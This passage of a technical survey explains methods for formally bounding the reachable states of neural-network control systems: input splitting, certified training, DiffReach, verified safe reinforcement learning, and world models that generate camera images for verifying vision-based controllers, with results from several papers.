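Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured how this replacement affects verification time in the adaptive cruise control problem. They kept the neural controller and replaced the equations of the two cars with neural ODEs trained on simulated data. NNVODE proved that the cars kept a safe distance in every version. The proof took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear one.

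## Narrower bounds by splitting and by training

The width of the computed sets depends on the size of the starting set and on the network's weights, so there are two ways to narrow the computed sets. Splitting cuts the starting set into small pieces, which takes more computation but leaves the model unchanged. Certified training adjusts the weights to keep the bounds narrow, which may make the model less accurate.

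### Splitting the starting set

Splitting means dividing the starting set into cells, bounding each cell separately and taking the union of the results. The union is sound because every starting state lies in some cell. Only the cells whose sets overlap the unsafe states need further work.

In the rotation example, suppose we cut the starting square into k equal pieces along each coordinate. Each cell has half-width 1/k, and ten recursive steps still multiply this by 11.2. The centre of a cell is a single point, so the analysis moves it exactly. Ten turns of 45 degrees amount to a quarter turn, and the outermost centres end up 0.349(1 − 1/k) from the origin in each coordinate. The union therefore has the half-width

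0.349(1 − 1/k) + 11.2/k ≈ 0.349 + 10.8/k.

With k = 8, or 64 cells, this is about 1.7, compared with 11.2 without splitting and a true value of 0.349. Coming within 10% of the true value takes k = 310, or 96,100 cells. The ratio between a recursive box and the true set doubles with every two further steps, so keeping the same relative accuracy takes about four times as many cells each time.

Splitting also reduces relaxation error. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], splitting at zero makes both neurons stable in each half, so CROWN returns the exact range for any slope. A union of cells can also follow a curved set. With eight pieces, the convex enclosures of the parabolic arc extend at most 0.016 beyond it vertically, whereas any single convex shape containing the arc also includes the distant point (0, 1).

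The main drawback of splitting is the number of cells: cutting each of n uncertain coordinates into k pieces produces kⁿ cells. Eight pieces per coordinate give 64 cells in two dimensions, 262,144 in six and about 69 billion in twelve. Coordinates that are known exactly need no cuts, and a graphics processor can bound many cells at once. In one test of DiffReach, Shen and Chou's reachability tool, using eight cells reduced the volume of the computed sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

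This advantage shrinks in higher dimensions, as with their ten-joint robot arm. Splitting the starting set into 512 cells narrowed the computed spread of the arm's tip positions from 0.84 to 0.74 along one axis and from 1.23 to 0.90 along the other, compared with sampled spreads of 0.48 and 0.63. The starting velocities of all ten joints were uncertain, so even halving each velocity range once would have taken 1,024 cells.

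### Choosing where to cut

Equal cuts waste computation where the bounds are already narrow. A simple alternative is to halve the longest side of each cell, but a long side may have little effect on the result. Some methods sample trajectories to find which sides have a large effect. Others measure overlap with the unsafe set, differentiate that measure with respect to each side length, and cut the side with the largest derivative.

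Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, also choose when to cut. They bound a system with known equations and a neural controller, using the embedding systems described earlier. Their algorithm treats each box as follows during each control period:

1. Run the embedding system for a small part of the period, such as a tenth, and measure how much the box has grown or shrunk.
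2. Extrapolate this rate to estimate the box's width at the end of the period.
3. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, return to the start of the period, halve the box along every coordinate and repeat the test on the 2ⁿ smaller boxes, down to a maximum depth.
4. Otherwise, finish the period and carry the box forward to the next one.

The algorithm usually spends most of its time running CROWN on the controller, so a second depth limit sets how far down the tree of boxes it reruns CROWN. Below that depth, a small box reuses the linear bounds that CROWN computed for the larger box around it. These bounds remain valid but are looser than new ones would be.

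A theorem in the paper explains why this helps. For a controller that acts continuously, the distance between the box's limits and any true trajectory at time t is at most

e^(ct)·w + (e^(ct) − 1)/c · (aN + bD),

where w is the largest initial distance, N is the error of the controller's bounds, D is the size of the disturbance, and a and b measure how strongly the system responds to the controller and the disturbance. The rate c describes how fast the embedding system pushes nearby boxes apart. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the width recursion for repeated steps. Cutting a box reduces w, and rerunning CROWN on the pieces reduces N. Smaller boxes can also have a lower rate c, but cutting the set of states does nothing to reduce D.

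Harapanahalli and colleagues compared their rule with others on a double integrator, a linear system whose state is a position and a velocity. The table shows the more precise of the two settings they tried for each method.

| Bounding method | Where it cuts | Time | Area of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding system | By estimated growth | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
| Embedding system | Uniformly | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
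| Linear programs (ReachLP) | Uniformly | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| Linear programs (ReachLP) | Guided by simulations | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| Lipschitz bounds (ReachLipBnB) | By branch and bound | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the cutting rule, because the others also use different bounds. The rule reduced the time by 43% and the area by 17%. On a vehicle with four state variables, it reduced the time by 22% and gave nearly the same volume. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, since cutting the range of each variable once produces 16 boxes for the vehicle and would produce 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

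Repeated splitting along a trajectory can also produce many overlapping boxes. In the rotation example, the area of each box grows by a factor of 1.62 per step, even though the true set shrinks. Keeping every box at its original size would therefore require at least 125 times as many boxes after ten steps.

### Certified training

Certified training adds the computed bounds to the quantity that training minimises. All the operations in bound propagation have derivatives almost everywhere, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to narrow the bounds. For a dynamics model, the objective can be

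prediction error + λ × width of the computed sets,

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and width.

The technique comes from image classification, where the aim is to prove that no small change to an image alters the predicted label. Training usually minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the worst outputs that the bounds allow. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) adds the squared width of the intervals at every layer to this sum, which directly penalizes wide bounds in the hidden layers as well.

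Training with IBP usually gives better results than training with tighter bounds, even though IBP is the loosest method. Tighter bounds are harder to optimise because they respond less smoothly to changes in the weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. For a two-layer linear network, this is the ratio of |W₂W₁|r to |W₂||W₁|r. In the paper's experiments, IBP training raised tightness almost to 1, whereas training without IBP barely changed it.

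A tightness of 1 restricts the signs of the weights. In a two-layer linear network, every path from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If all the weights are nonzero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product W₂W₁ can be chosen freely. For a model with 12 state variables, that is 23 of 144.

The loss of accuracy can be large. The table combines results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The figures for standard and adversarial training come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024). The others come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which searched more widely for good training settings. A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a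 verifier can prove that the label stays correct.

| Training | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 91.3% | Not given |
| Adversarial examples only | 2/255 | 88.7% | About 0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% |

SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial input rather than to the whole set of permitted changes. MTL-IBP averages the IBP loss with the loss on an adversarial input. Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst-case loss, but the final proofs are still sound because a sound verifier checks the trained network.

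Kaulen and colleagues found that progress has stalled at the larger radius, where plain IBP is still competitive. They tuned their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, and showed that tuning on separate images gives lower accuracies. The accuracies in the table are therefore somewhat inflated.

A change of 8/255 rarely alters what a photograph shows, so the task doesn't require such a large loss of accuracy. Most of the loss must come from the training method and the limits of the networks. A dynamics model has far fewer inputs than an image classifier and often represents a smoother function, so it may lose less. However, IBP is a poor choice for models of the form x + N(x, u)·dt. A strong penalty favours a model that predicts the rate of change without using the state, because the IBP interval is narrowest when N does not depend on the state.

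### Training a controller that can be verified

If the dynamics model is fixed, training can adjust the controller instead. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train neural controllers to earn a high reward and be provably safe for the first K steps from every state in a starting region. They assume the dynamics are a known ReLU network.

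It is hard to train for the full horizon from the beginning, because the bounds on K steps are then too loose to give useful gradients. Training therefore starts from a controller that has already learned the task and extends the horizon one step at a time:

1. Split the starting region into a grid, cutting mainly the coordinates that appear in the safety constraints.
2. For k = 1, bound the states reachable after k steps from each cell, and find the cells whose bounds overlap the unsafe set.
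3. Train the controller on a loss that combines the reward, the safety of sampled trajectories and a penalty on the overlap. Stop when no overlap remains or a limit on training rounds is reached.
4. Store the cells whose bounds came close to the unsafe set, together with the step at which this happened.
5. Increase k by one and repeat from step 2, including the stored cells in the penalty.

The stored cells matter because a change that makes step 20 safe can make step 5 unsafe again. For an obstacle that occupies the interval [a, b], and a computed interval [l, u], the penalty is

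max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0).

This is zero when the two intervals don't overlap and positive when they do, so training stops narrowing the bounds once they clear the obstacle.

Wu and colleagues save memory by bounding long horizons in blocks of steps, enclosing the reachable set in a box between blocks, and computing gradients only through the last block. With a 20-step horizon, 20 rounds of lane-following training on one cell took 24.8 seconds this way and 185.5 seconds when they bounded all the steps together.

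If a single controller still fails from some starting cells, the method groups those cells by the constraint they violate, trains a copy of the controller for each group, and repeats until every cell has a verified controller. At run time, the system looks up the starting state and uses the controller verified for it. On the hardest task, a quadrotor in three dimensions, one controller was verified for 74.7% of the starting cells, and several controllers together were verified for all of them.

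Wu and colleagues compared their method with five existing algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. The verified horizon is the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every state in the starting region.

| Task | State variables | Verified horizon | Best baseline | Reward | Highest baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
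| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The verified controllers also had no safety violations in 500-step tests from ten million sampled starting states. They lost a large amount of reward only in lane following, where they scored 44% below the best baseline.

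The baselines have short verified horizons for different reasons on different tasks. On lane following, four of the five baselines passed the full 80-step check on more than 98% of the cells, but a single failing cell ends the verified horizon. Sampling also found a few real violations there. On the quadrotor with moving obstacles, every baseline was safe from more than 99% of the sampled states, but the verifier could not prove 50-step safety for any cell for four of the five. Loose bounds must account for most of that gap, which is where training for verification helps most.

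The proofs still cover only short periods. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. The dynamics networks are also tiny, with two hidden layers of 6 to 16 neurons each. Networks that small are easy to bound, but they may approximate a quadrotor's equations poorly, and the proofs do not account for that error.

### DiffReach

DiffReach is designed to be fast enough for use inside training and planning. It describes each reachable set by a linear Taylor model,

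x = c + Az + e,

where z ranges over the starting box, scaled to a standard size, and e lies in an interval I. The matrix A records how each coordinate depends on the starting state. This form always has the same number of entries, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of sets in parallel. For continuous time, the tool can add one term that multiplies z by the elapsed time.

Ordinary CROWN usually gives its lower and upper functions different slopes. DiffReach requires them to share one slope matrix, so the result is a linear function plus an interval. This can loosen the bounds. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with the chord as the upper line for the second ReLU, the shared slope forces α = ½, whereas α = 1 would give exact bounds.

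For a discrete-time model, each step works as follows:

1. Write the network's input as c + Az + e and treat z and e as separate inputs, by placing one extra linear layer in front of the network.
2. Run CROWN with a shared slope, which bounds the next state by Pz + Qe + d plus an interval.
3. Replace Qe with an interval and add it to the other one.
4. Use the result, a linear function of z plus one interval, as the input to the next step.

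The method keeps the link to the starting state through every step. In the rotation example, it returns the exact half-width of 0.349 after ten steps, although it bounds only one step at a time. Wrapping still affects the interval e, which step 3 boxes again each time. For continuous time, DiffReach uses Picard iteration for the dynamics and the same version of CROWN for the controller.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach's speed and tightness with those of two other tools that run on GPUs. DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN applied to all ten steps at once, and its bounds were only slightly looser. In continuous time, it took slightly longer than immrax but gave much tighter sets. Up to 95% of immrax's sets became infinitely large through numerical overflow, and its bounds were still loose when the starting set was split into 64 parts.

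Neither comparison used a trained dynamics model. The test against CROWN used a network with random weights, and the test against immrax used the equations of a quadrotor. The table shows what each experiment analysed.

| Experiment | Dynamics | Role of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against CROWN | Untrained network | Dynamics |
| Speed against immrax | Quadrotor equations | Not the dynamics |
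| T-pushing, planning | Learned, 5 state variables | Dynamics |
| T-pushing, low-level control | Learned neural ODE | Dynamics and controller |
| Quadrotor, planning | Learned, 3 position variables | Dynamics |
| Quadrotor, low-level control | Equations, 12 state variables | Controller |

The drone swarm and the robot arm also appear to have hand-written dynamics, since Shen and Chou describe no training for either. The swarm is the best evidence that the method can handle many variables. Bounding 100 steps took 0.20 seconds for the swarm's 72 state variables and 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor's 12. These times do not show that a learned model with 72 state variables would be equally easy to bound.

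Because the calculation is differentiable, gradient descent can also reduce the size of the computed sets. In the test where splitting into eight cells reduced the volume from 91.9 to 27.6 in 4.8 milliseconds, 20 gradient steps reduced it to 18.2 in 108 milliseconds. Gradient steps in the planner change the chosen actions and therefore the exact reachable set, whereas splitting only narrows the bounds around that set.

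### Training with a width penalty

For each training trajectory, DiffReach adds up the widths of the reachable sets over all coordinates and steps. If V is this sum, the training objective is

prediction error + λ·log(1 + V),

averaged over the trajectories. The logarithm prevents a few very wide sets from dominating the gradient. The prediction error covers several steps, with more weight on later ones.

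Training starts with one step and gradually extends the horizon, as in the method of Wu and colleagues. The starting box is initially larger than its target size and shrinks during training, whereas training for image classifiers usually starts with no perturbation and increases it.

Shen and Chou tested the trained models and controllers on 1,000 random starting boxes for T-pushing and 1,000 for the quadrotor. Training with the penalty gave much tighter reachable sets than ordinary training, though they report that prediction and tracking were slightly worse. To estimate how small the sets could be, they ran 64 starting states from each box through the true dynamics and drew a box around the results. The certified sets were much closer to these sampled boxes when training included the penalty.

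They also extended the quadrotor analysis to five times the original horizon. The table gives the median ratio between the certified and sampled volumes.

| Horizon | Learned dynamics, discrete time | Neural control, continuous time | Neural control, split into 8 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2× | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 4× | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
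| 5× | 1.89 | 18.6 | 6.24 |

The learned dynamics model has only three state variables, which may be partly why it seems much easier to bound. It predicts position from velocity commands and leaves out the tilt and rotation that make a quadrotor hard to analyse. The continuous-time test includes all 12 state variables. If its volumes cover all 12, its ratio of 18.6 means that each side is too long by a factor of about 1.28. The learned model's ratio of 1.89 in three dimensions gives a similar factor of about 1.24.

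More seriously, the continuous-time sets became infinite for 42% of the trajectories without splitting and for 24% with cuts in the roll, pitch and yaw angles. The medians leave out these failures, so they describe only the easier cases. They also cover different trajectories with and without splitting, which helps explain why splitting appears to make the bounds looser at twice the original horizon.

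### Planning with reachable sets

DiffReach's planner computes reachable sets for every action sequence it samples, and scores each sequence by

task cost + C·max(0, −G),

where G is negative if the reachable sets violate a safety requirement, and C is the weight of the penalty. The best sequence can then go through a few gradient steps. On the T-pushing robot, the planner ran about ten times a second, or five with gradient steps. The safety requirement is only a penalty, so a low-scoring plan can still violate it. The computed sets certify the chosen plan for the learned model only if G is not negative.

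Shen and Chou compared three combinations in simulation: the full method, an ordinary planner with the same certified models, and an ordinary planner with ordinary models. All three did about equally well with small disturbances. With large ones, the full method succeeded most often, and the ordinary planner with ordinary models succeeded far less often, especially on the quadrotor. In one failed run, that planner placed the pusher too close to the T-shaped block and knocked the block off course. The test with a real robot arm showed that the planner can run in real time, but did not measure a success rate.

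Bounds can also help find a plan, without proving anything about it. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BaB-ND*, split the set of possible action sequences into parts and estimate the lowest cost of any sequence in each part. If this estimate is higher than the cost of the best plan found so far, the search discards that part and concentrates its samples on the remaining ones.

BaB-ND computes the estimates with a modified CROWN, and they are deliberately unsound. Sound bounds on a network unrolled over many steps are too loose to rule anything out, so BaB-ND takes the range of each hidden neuron from sampled action sequences and stops the backward pass early. The true range may be wider, so the search can discard the best plan. But every plan it returns is an actual action sequence with a known objective value under the model.

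This trade-off allowed Shen and colleagues to plan 20 steps ahead with a model of more than 500,000 parameters. Within 300 seconds, an exact mixed-integer solver found the best plan in only 6 of 36 simpler test problems and found no plan in 27. BaB-ND also found plans with lower objective values than sampling methods did when a robot had to push a block around obstacles or merge two blocks into a rectangle.

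### Whether an easily bounded model is still accurate

A width penalty can shrink the computed sets by bringing them closer to the model's exact reachable sets, which makes the analysis more precise. It can also shrink the exact sets themselves. The model then predicts that nearby states stay closer together, which is correct only if they do so in the real system.

A one-dimensional example shows the second effect. Let the real system be x′ = ax with a > 0, and the model x′ = âx. If the training states have mean square s² and the starting interval has half-width r, the one-step objective is

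(a − â)²s² + λ·2âr,

which is smallest at â = a − λr/s², as long as this is positive. The bounds are exact, so the penalty can only shrink the model's own set. With a = 1, s = 1, r = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, training gives â = 0.995. The one-step error is tiny, but after 50 steps the predicted set is 22% narrower than the real one. Training on multi-step predictions, as DiffReach does, penalises such drift more heavily but doesn't remove the incentive.

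Penalising recursive boxes adds another bias. For a linear model with two state variables, the boxes are not exact over two steps if the off-diagonal entries of its matrix have opposite signs, unless both diagonal entries are zero, as in a quarter turn. But without opposite signs, both eigenvalues are real, so the model can't spiral toward a resting point as a damped pendulum does. The penalty therefore discourages the terms that make the pendulum swing back. DiffReach avoids this for the linear part of the model because it tracks how later states depend on the starting state.

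The published results cannot rule out these effects. Shen and Chou show the prediction errors only in plots and do not state how large the increase was. The average error can also stay small while the model badly underestimates how far states spread in a few situations. Their comparison with sampled boxes from the true dynamics is more informative, because a model that contracted too much would tend to produce sets smaller than the sampled ones. But comparing volumes does not show whether a set is in the right place. Shen and Chou check this by plotting a few sets against real trajectories, and the two overlap closely. Counting how many real trajectories leave the certified sets would be a stronger test.

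This test matters most for pushing tasks. When the pusher passes close to the block, a small difference in position decides whether they touch, and the possible outcomes diverge quickly. An accurate model needs a wide reachable set there, but the width penalty favors a narrow one. Shen and Chou list dynamics with many contacts among the problems their method doesn't yet handle well.

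## World models that generate images

Many robots have to act on camera images instead of a measured state. Their controller C is a network that takes an image and returns an action. To bound the actions, a verifier needs to know which images the camera can produce from each state, and no formula supplies this for a real scene. Several groups therefore train a second network, g, that draws the camera's view of a given state x. One step of the closed loop becomes

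x′ = f(x, C(g(x, z))),

where z stands for anything that affects the image apart from the state, such as the light. The network g is a world model that predicts observations. In the studies that compute sound bounds, f consists of known equations of motion, so the learned model replaces the camera and not the dynamics. The combination C(g(x, z)) is an ordinary network with a few inputs and one or two outputs, and all the earlier bounding methods apply to it. The difficulty lies in the thousands of pixels in the middle.

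### From uncertain states to uncertain pixels

In a simple example, a row of pixels shows one dark object at position p. Pixel i has darkness 1 when the object is centred on it, falling linearly to 0 when the object is one pixel away. A simple controller can recover the position by summing i times the darkness of pixel i over all pixels, which gives exactly p.

If p lies between 49 and 52, each pixel from 49 to 52 can have any darkness between 0 and 1. Interval bounds treat the pixels as unrelated, so the computed set of images includes one with no object and one with four objects side by side. The computed range of the controller's estimate is therefore 0 to 49 + 50 + 51 + 52 = 202, although the true range is 49 to 52.

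Linear bounds are much tighter when the object moves by less than a pixel. For p between 49 and 49.5, pixel 49 has darkness 50 − p and pixel 50 has darkness p − 49. Both are linear, so CROWN returns the exact range, while IBP returns [24.5, 74]. Over a longer move, a pixel darkens and then brightens again, and no straight line follows that curve closely. The resulting loose bounds on the image widen the range of possible actions, which widens the set of next states and makes the bounds on the next image even looser.

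### GANs as camera models

The approach began with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generator receives the state and a few random numbers, called latents, which account for differences between images of the same state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used a GAN to verify an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, with images of only 128 pixels.

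That method divided the states into a grid of cells, bounded the steering command for each cell, and then combined the range of commands with the range of states as if the command did not depend on the state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) kept this dependence by bounding the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together. It also unrolled two or more steps before mapping the result back to grid cells. On the taxiing task, the original method's reachable set settled at 661 cells. Bounding the whole loop reduced this to 383 cells, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 240.

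CROWN failed on this task because the equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the initial bounds on that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues instead used an exact method for ReLU networks, which is feasible only when the network is small.

Their second task was an emergency braking system with larger images, in which a controller acting 20 times a second must stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. In simulations, 3,463 of them led to collisions. When the verifier analysed one step at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, even at low speeds far from the obstacle. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. When the reachable set touches the next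 cell, the verifier adds that whole cell, so the set grows by a full cell toward the obstacle at every step.

Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. The remaining 3,868 cells (38.7%) stayed undecided. When Cai and colleagues limited the controller to ten actions a second, the undecided share fell to 7.4%, and at five a second it fell to 3.5%. The car braked slightly worse at the lower rates, but the verifier had fewer steps over which to lose precision.

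These proofs depend on the range chosen for the latents. The range was −0.8 to 0.8 for taxiing and −0.01 to 0.01 for braking. If the braking GAN drew its latents from a standard normal distribution in training, as is common, a single latent would fall within 0.01 of zero less than 1% of the time. The verified set would then leave out most of the images the GAN can generate. Because the latents have no physical meaning, nobody can say which weather or lighting the proof covers.

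### A camera model without latents

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the latents altogether. Their model is a decoder that turns each state into exactly one image of 96 × 96 pixels. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the real and generated pixels, with more weight on the parts of the image that matter, such as the pole or the car.
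- The control loss is the squared difference between the action that the controller takes on the real image and the one it takes on the generated image.

The control loss ties the model to one controller, so a new controller may need a new camera model. The loss also accounts for only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Geng and colleagues compared trajectories under real camera images with trajectories under generated ones. For CartPole, the gap for 95% of trajectories was at most 1.472 with a GAN, 0.111 with the decoder alone, and 0.093 with the decoder and the control loss.

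A trajectory's robustness is positive if the trajectory satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. If a verifier's robustness interval for a box of starting states excludes zero, then either all trajectories from that box satisfy the property or all violate it. With the same boxes and verifier, these intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the decoder than with a GAN, and the reachable tubes were 2 to 637 times smaller.

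The size of the sets computed for a GAN depends on its latent range. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the GAN's latents ranged from −0.8 to 0.8, as in the taxiing task. With this range, the sets computed for MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, grew to cover the whole state space. A range as narrow as the one for the braking system would presumably have given smaller sets.

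### Which bounds work on images

The first version used only star sets, which are zonotopes with extra linear constraints on the numbers that scale their directions. Star sets pass through weighted sums and convolutions exactly, but computing with them is slow. Verifying 20 steps from a few thousand cells took 1.5 to 3.5 hours on 64 processor cores, depending on the task. A revised version compares star sets with IBP, CROWN and a mixed method that uses linear bounds for the decoder and controller and intervals for the equations of motion. Even the tightest tubes in this comparison were wider than the true reachable sets.

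IBP can bound many more cells in the same time, but this does not make up for its looser bounds. On a CartPole task with four uncertain state variables, Geng and colleagues ran IBP and the mixed method for 800 seconds each with uniform splitting. IBP bounded about nine times as many cells but decided none of the starting set, while the mixed method decided all but 27.5%. On MountainCar, with 400 seconds, IBP left 27.5% undecided and the mixed method 0.9%. Both methods did poorly on a braking system with four uncertain quantities, leaving 89% and 87% undecided.

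They also measured where the excess width comes from. For each starting box, they computed one tube with bounds on everything and another with a sampled range of actions, so that only the equations of motion added width. The difference between the two tubes gives the share caused by the decoder and controller, which averaged 67% to 78% across the four tasks. The share was 36% to 62% for boxes 1% as wide as the starting set and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide. This fits the example of the moving object, where linear bounds are exact for small moves and poor for large ones. The shares are estimates because the sampled range of actions is not sound.

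### Splitting where the actions change

Since the image causes most of the width, it makes sense to split the starting box along the coordinate that most affects the controller's actions. Geng and colleagues call this action-guided splitting. Their method simulates trajectories to estimate how far the controller's actions diverge over the following steps when one coordinate varies, then halves the box along the coordinate with the largest effect. They use a separate statistical model to choose which boxes the verifier handles first.

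The table shows the share of the starting set that was still undecided at the time limit, which was 400 seconds for the pendulum and 800 seconds for the other two tasks. All the rules used the same mixed bounds and ordering.

| Coordinate to cut | Pendulum | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20.44% | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| The widest | 12.64% | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| The one that most affects the predicted robustness | 4.29% | 63.36% | 60.96% |
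| The one that most affects the current action | 7.85% | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| The one that most affects later actions | 4.31% | 8.18% | 55.55% |

The cart's velocity explains the large differences on CartPole. A single image does not show the velocity, so it does not affect the current action, and the rule based on that action never cuts it. The velocity also has little direct effect on the robustness, but it changes the cart's position, which changes the next images and therefore the next actions. Action-guided splitting chose the velocity for 34% of its cuts, compared with 6% for the rule based on robustness.

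The fall from 21.88% to 8.18% overstates the benefit a little, because cutting the widest side already lowers the figure to 17.94%. With only two uncertain coordinates, the method has no clear advantage. On the pendulum it tied with the rule based on robustness, and on MountainCar every rule left about 1% undecided.

### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latents but give each one a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking task, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 simulated drives, each with its own sun height, and trained the model on 150 of them, giving the network the true height for every image. A box of latents then corresponds to a range of lighting conditions that an engineer can describe.

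They also chose layers that a verifier can bound tightly. The state passes through linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, which fix the geometry of the scene. The latent z then adjusts the brightness and contrast of each feature map h:

h′ = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The only new operation is a product of two bounded quantities, and the four linear inequalities for xy cover it. For normalisation they used batch normalisation, which multiplies by fixed numbers once training is over and so costs no precision.

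The resulting network has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that Cai and colleagues released for colour images. On held-out images, its output had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the GAN. The test favoured the new model in two ways. It received the true height of the sun for each image, while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. It was also trained on images from the same simulated town and braking controller as the test images, though from different drives, whereas the GAN's training data is unpublished.

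### Resolving the braking benchmark

To verify each cell, Akinwande and colleagues apply a series of methods and stop when one of them settles it:

1. Simulate 5,000 random trajectories and mark the cell unsafe if one of them ends in a collision.
2. Bound the reachable states one step at a time, with optimised slopes.
3. Split the cell into smaller ones, usually up to 36 but 144 for three of the grayscale cells, and bound each separately.
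4. Unroll several steps and bound them together.
5. Work backward from the obstacle. Compute the set of states from which a collision is still possible in the remaining time, and check that the reachable set at some intermediate step lies outside it.

They first ran the procedure on the grayscale benchmark with the same GAN that Cai and colleagues had used, then on the colour benchmark with their own world model.

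| Camera model | Verifier | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The procedure settled every grayscale cell, including the 38% that had been open. Those open cells took almost all the computing time, at about 16 minutes each, while the 2,669 cells with existing proofs took less than ten hours in total. On the colour version, it settled over 80% of the cells, and all but three of the rest were still awaiting analysis when the results appeared. Akinwande and colleagues expect the full colour benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells are as hard as the last grayscale ones.

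Backward analysis accounted for most of the proofs, with 3,774 of the 6,536 in grayscale and 4,216 of the 4,677 in colour. A stop can take up to 238 steps, and forward bounds have to stay tight enough over all of them. When forward and backward analysis meet partway, each has fewer steps to cover. Unrolling, which had been essential for Cai and colleagues, settled only three grayscale cells and no colour ones, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

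The complete result covers the GAN only for latents between −0.01 and 0.01, so it provides little information about different lighting. The colour result does cover a range of lighting, but with a simpler controller than the original benchmark's. Akinwande and colleagues replaced that controller's attention layers with convolutions. In ten GPU-hours they could prove 120 cells safe with the convolutional version and only ten with an attention version of the original size, although the larger attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately. They do not claim that the bounds account for every floating-point error.

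### Whether a camera model needs latents

Geng and colleagues regard the latents as noise that widens the set of images without corresponding to any physical state. Akinwande and colleagues reply that a model with one image per state is easier to verify because it leaves out the variation that makes camera systems hard to verify.

Each view suits its own test problems. CartPole, MountainCar and the pendulum come from a standard simulator in which the state fully determines the picture, so the decoder doesn't need latents. But a road looks different at noon and at dusk, even from the same distance. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 at noon and 0.2 at dusk, and both appear equally often in training, the single value with the lowest squared error is 0.5. A decoder without latents would learn an average image that the camera may never record, and even a tight proof about that image would cover neither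 noon nor dusk. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

For outdoor cameras, physical latents therefore seem better. They address the complaint that nobody can set sensible limits on a latent, and they lose less precision than a GAN's random inputs because there can be fewer of them. But the published model has only one latent, and clouds, shadows, other vehicles and dirt on the lens would each need their own. Each added latent is another input to bound and possibly to split. The analysis also lets the sun's height change freely at every step, which is sound but loosens the bounds by including drives in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. Treating the sun's height as a state variable that stays constant during a drive would exclude these cases. Neither group has tested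 both designs on the same task with the same verifier.

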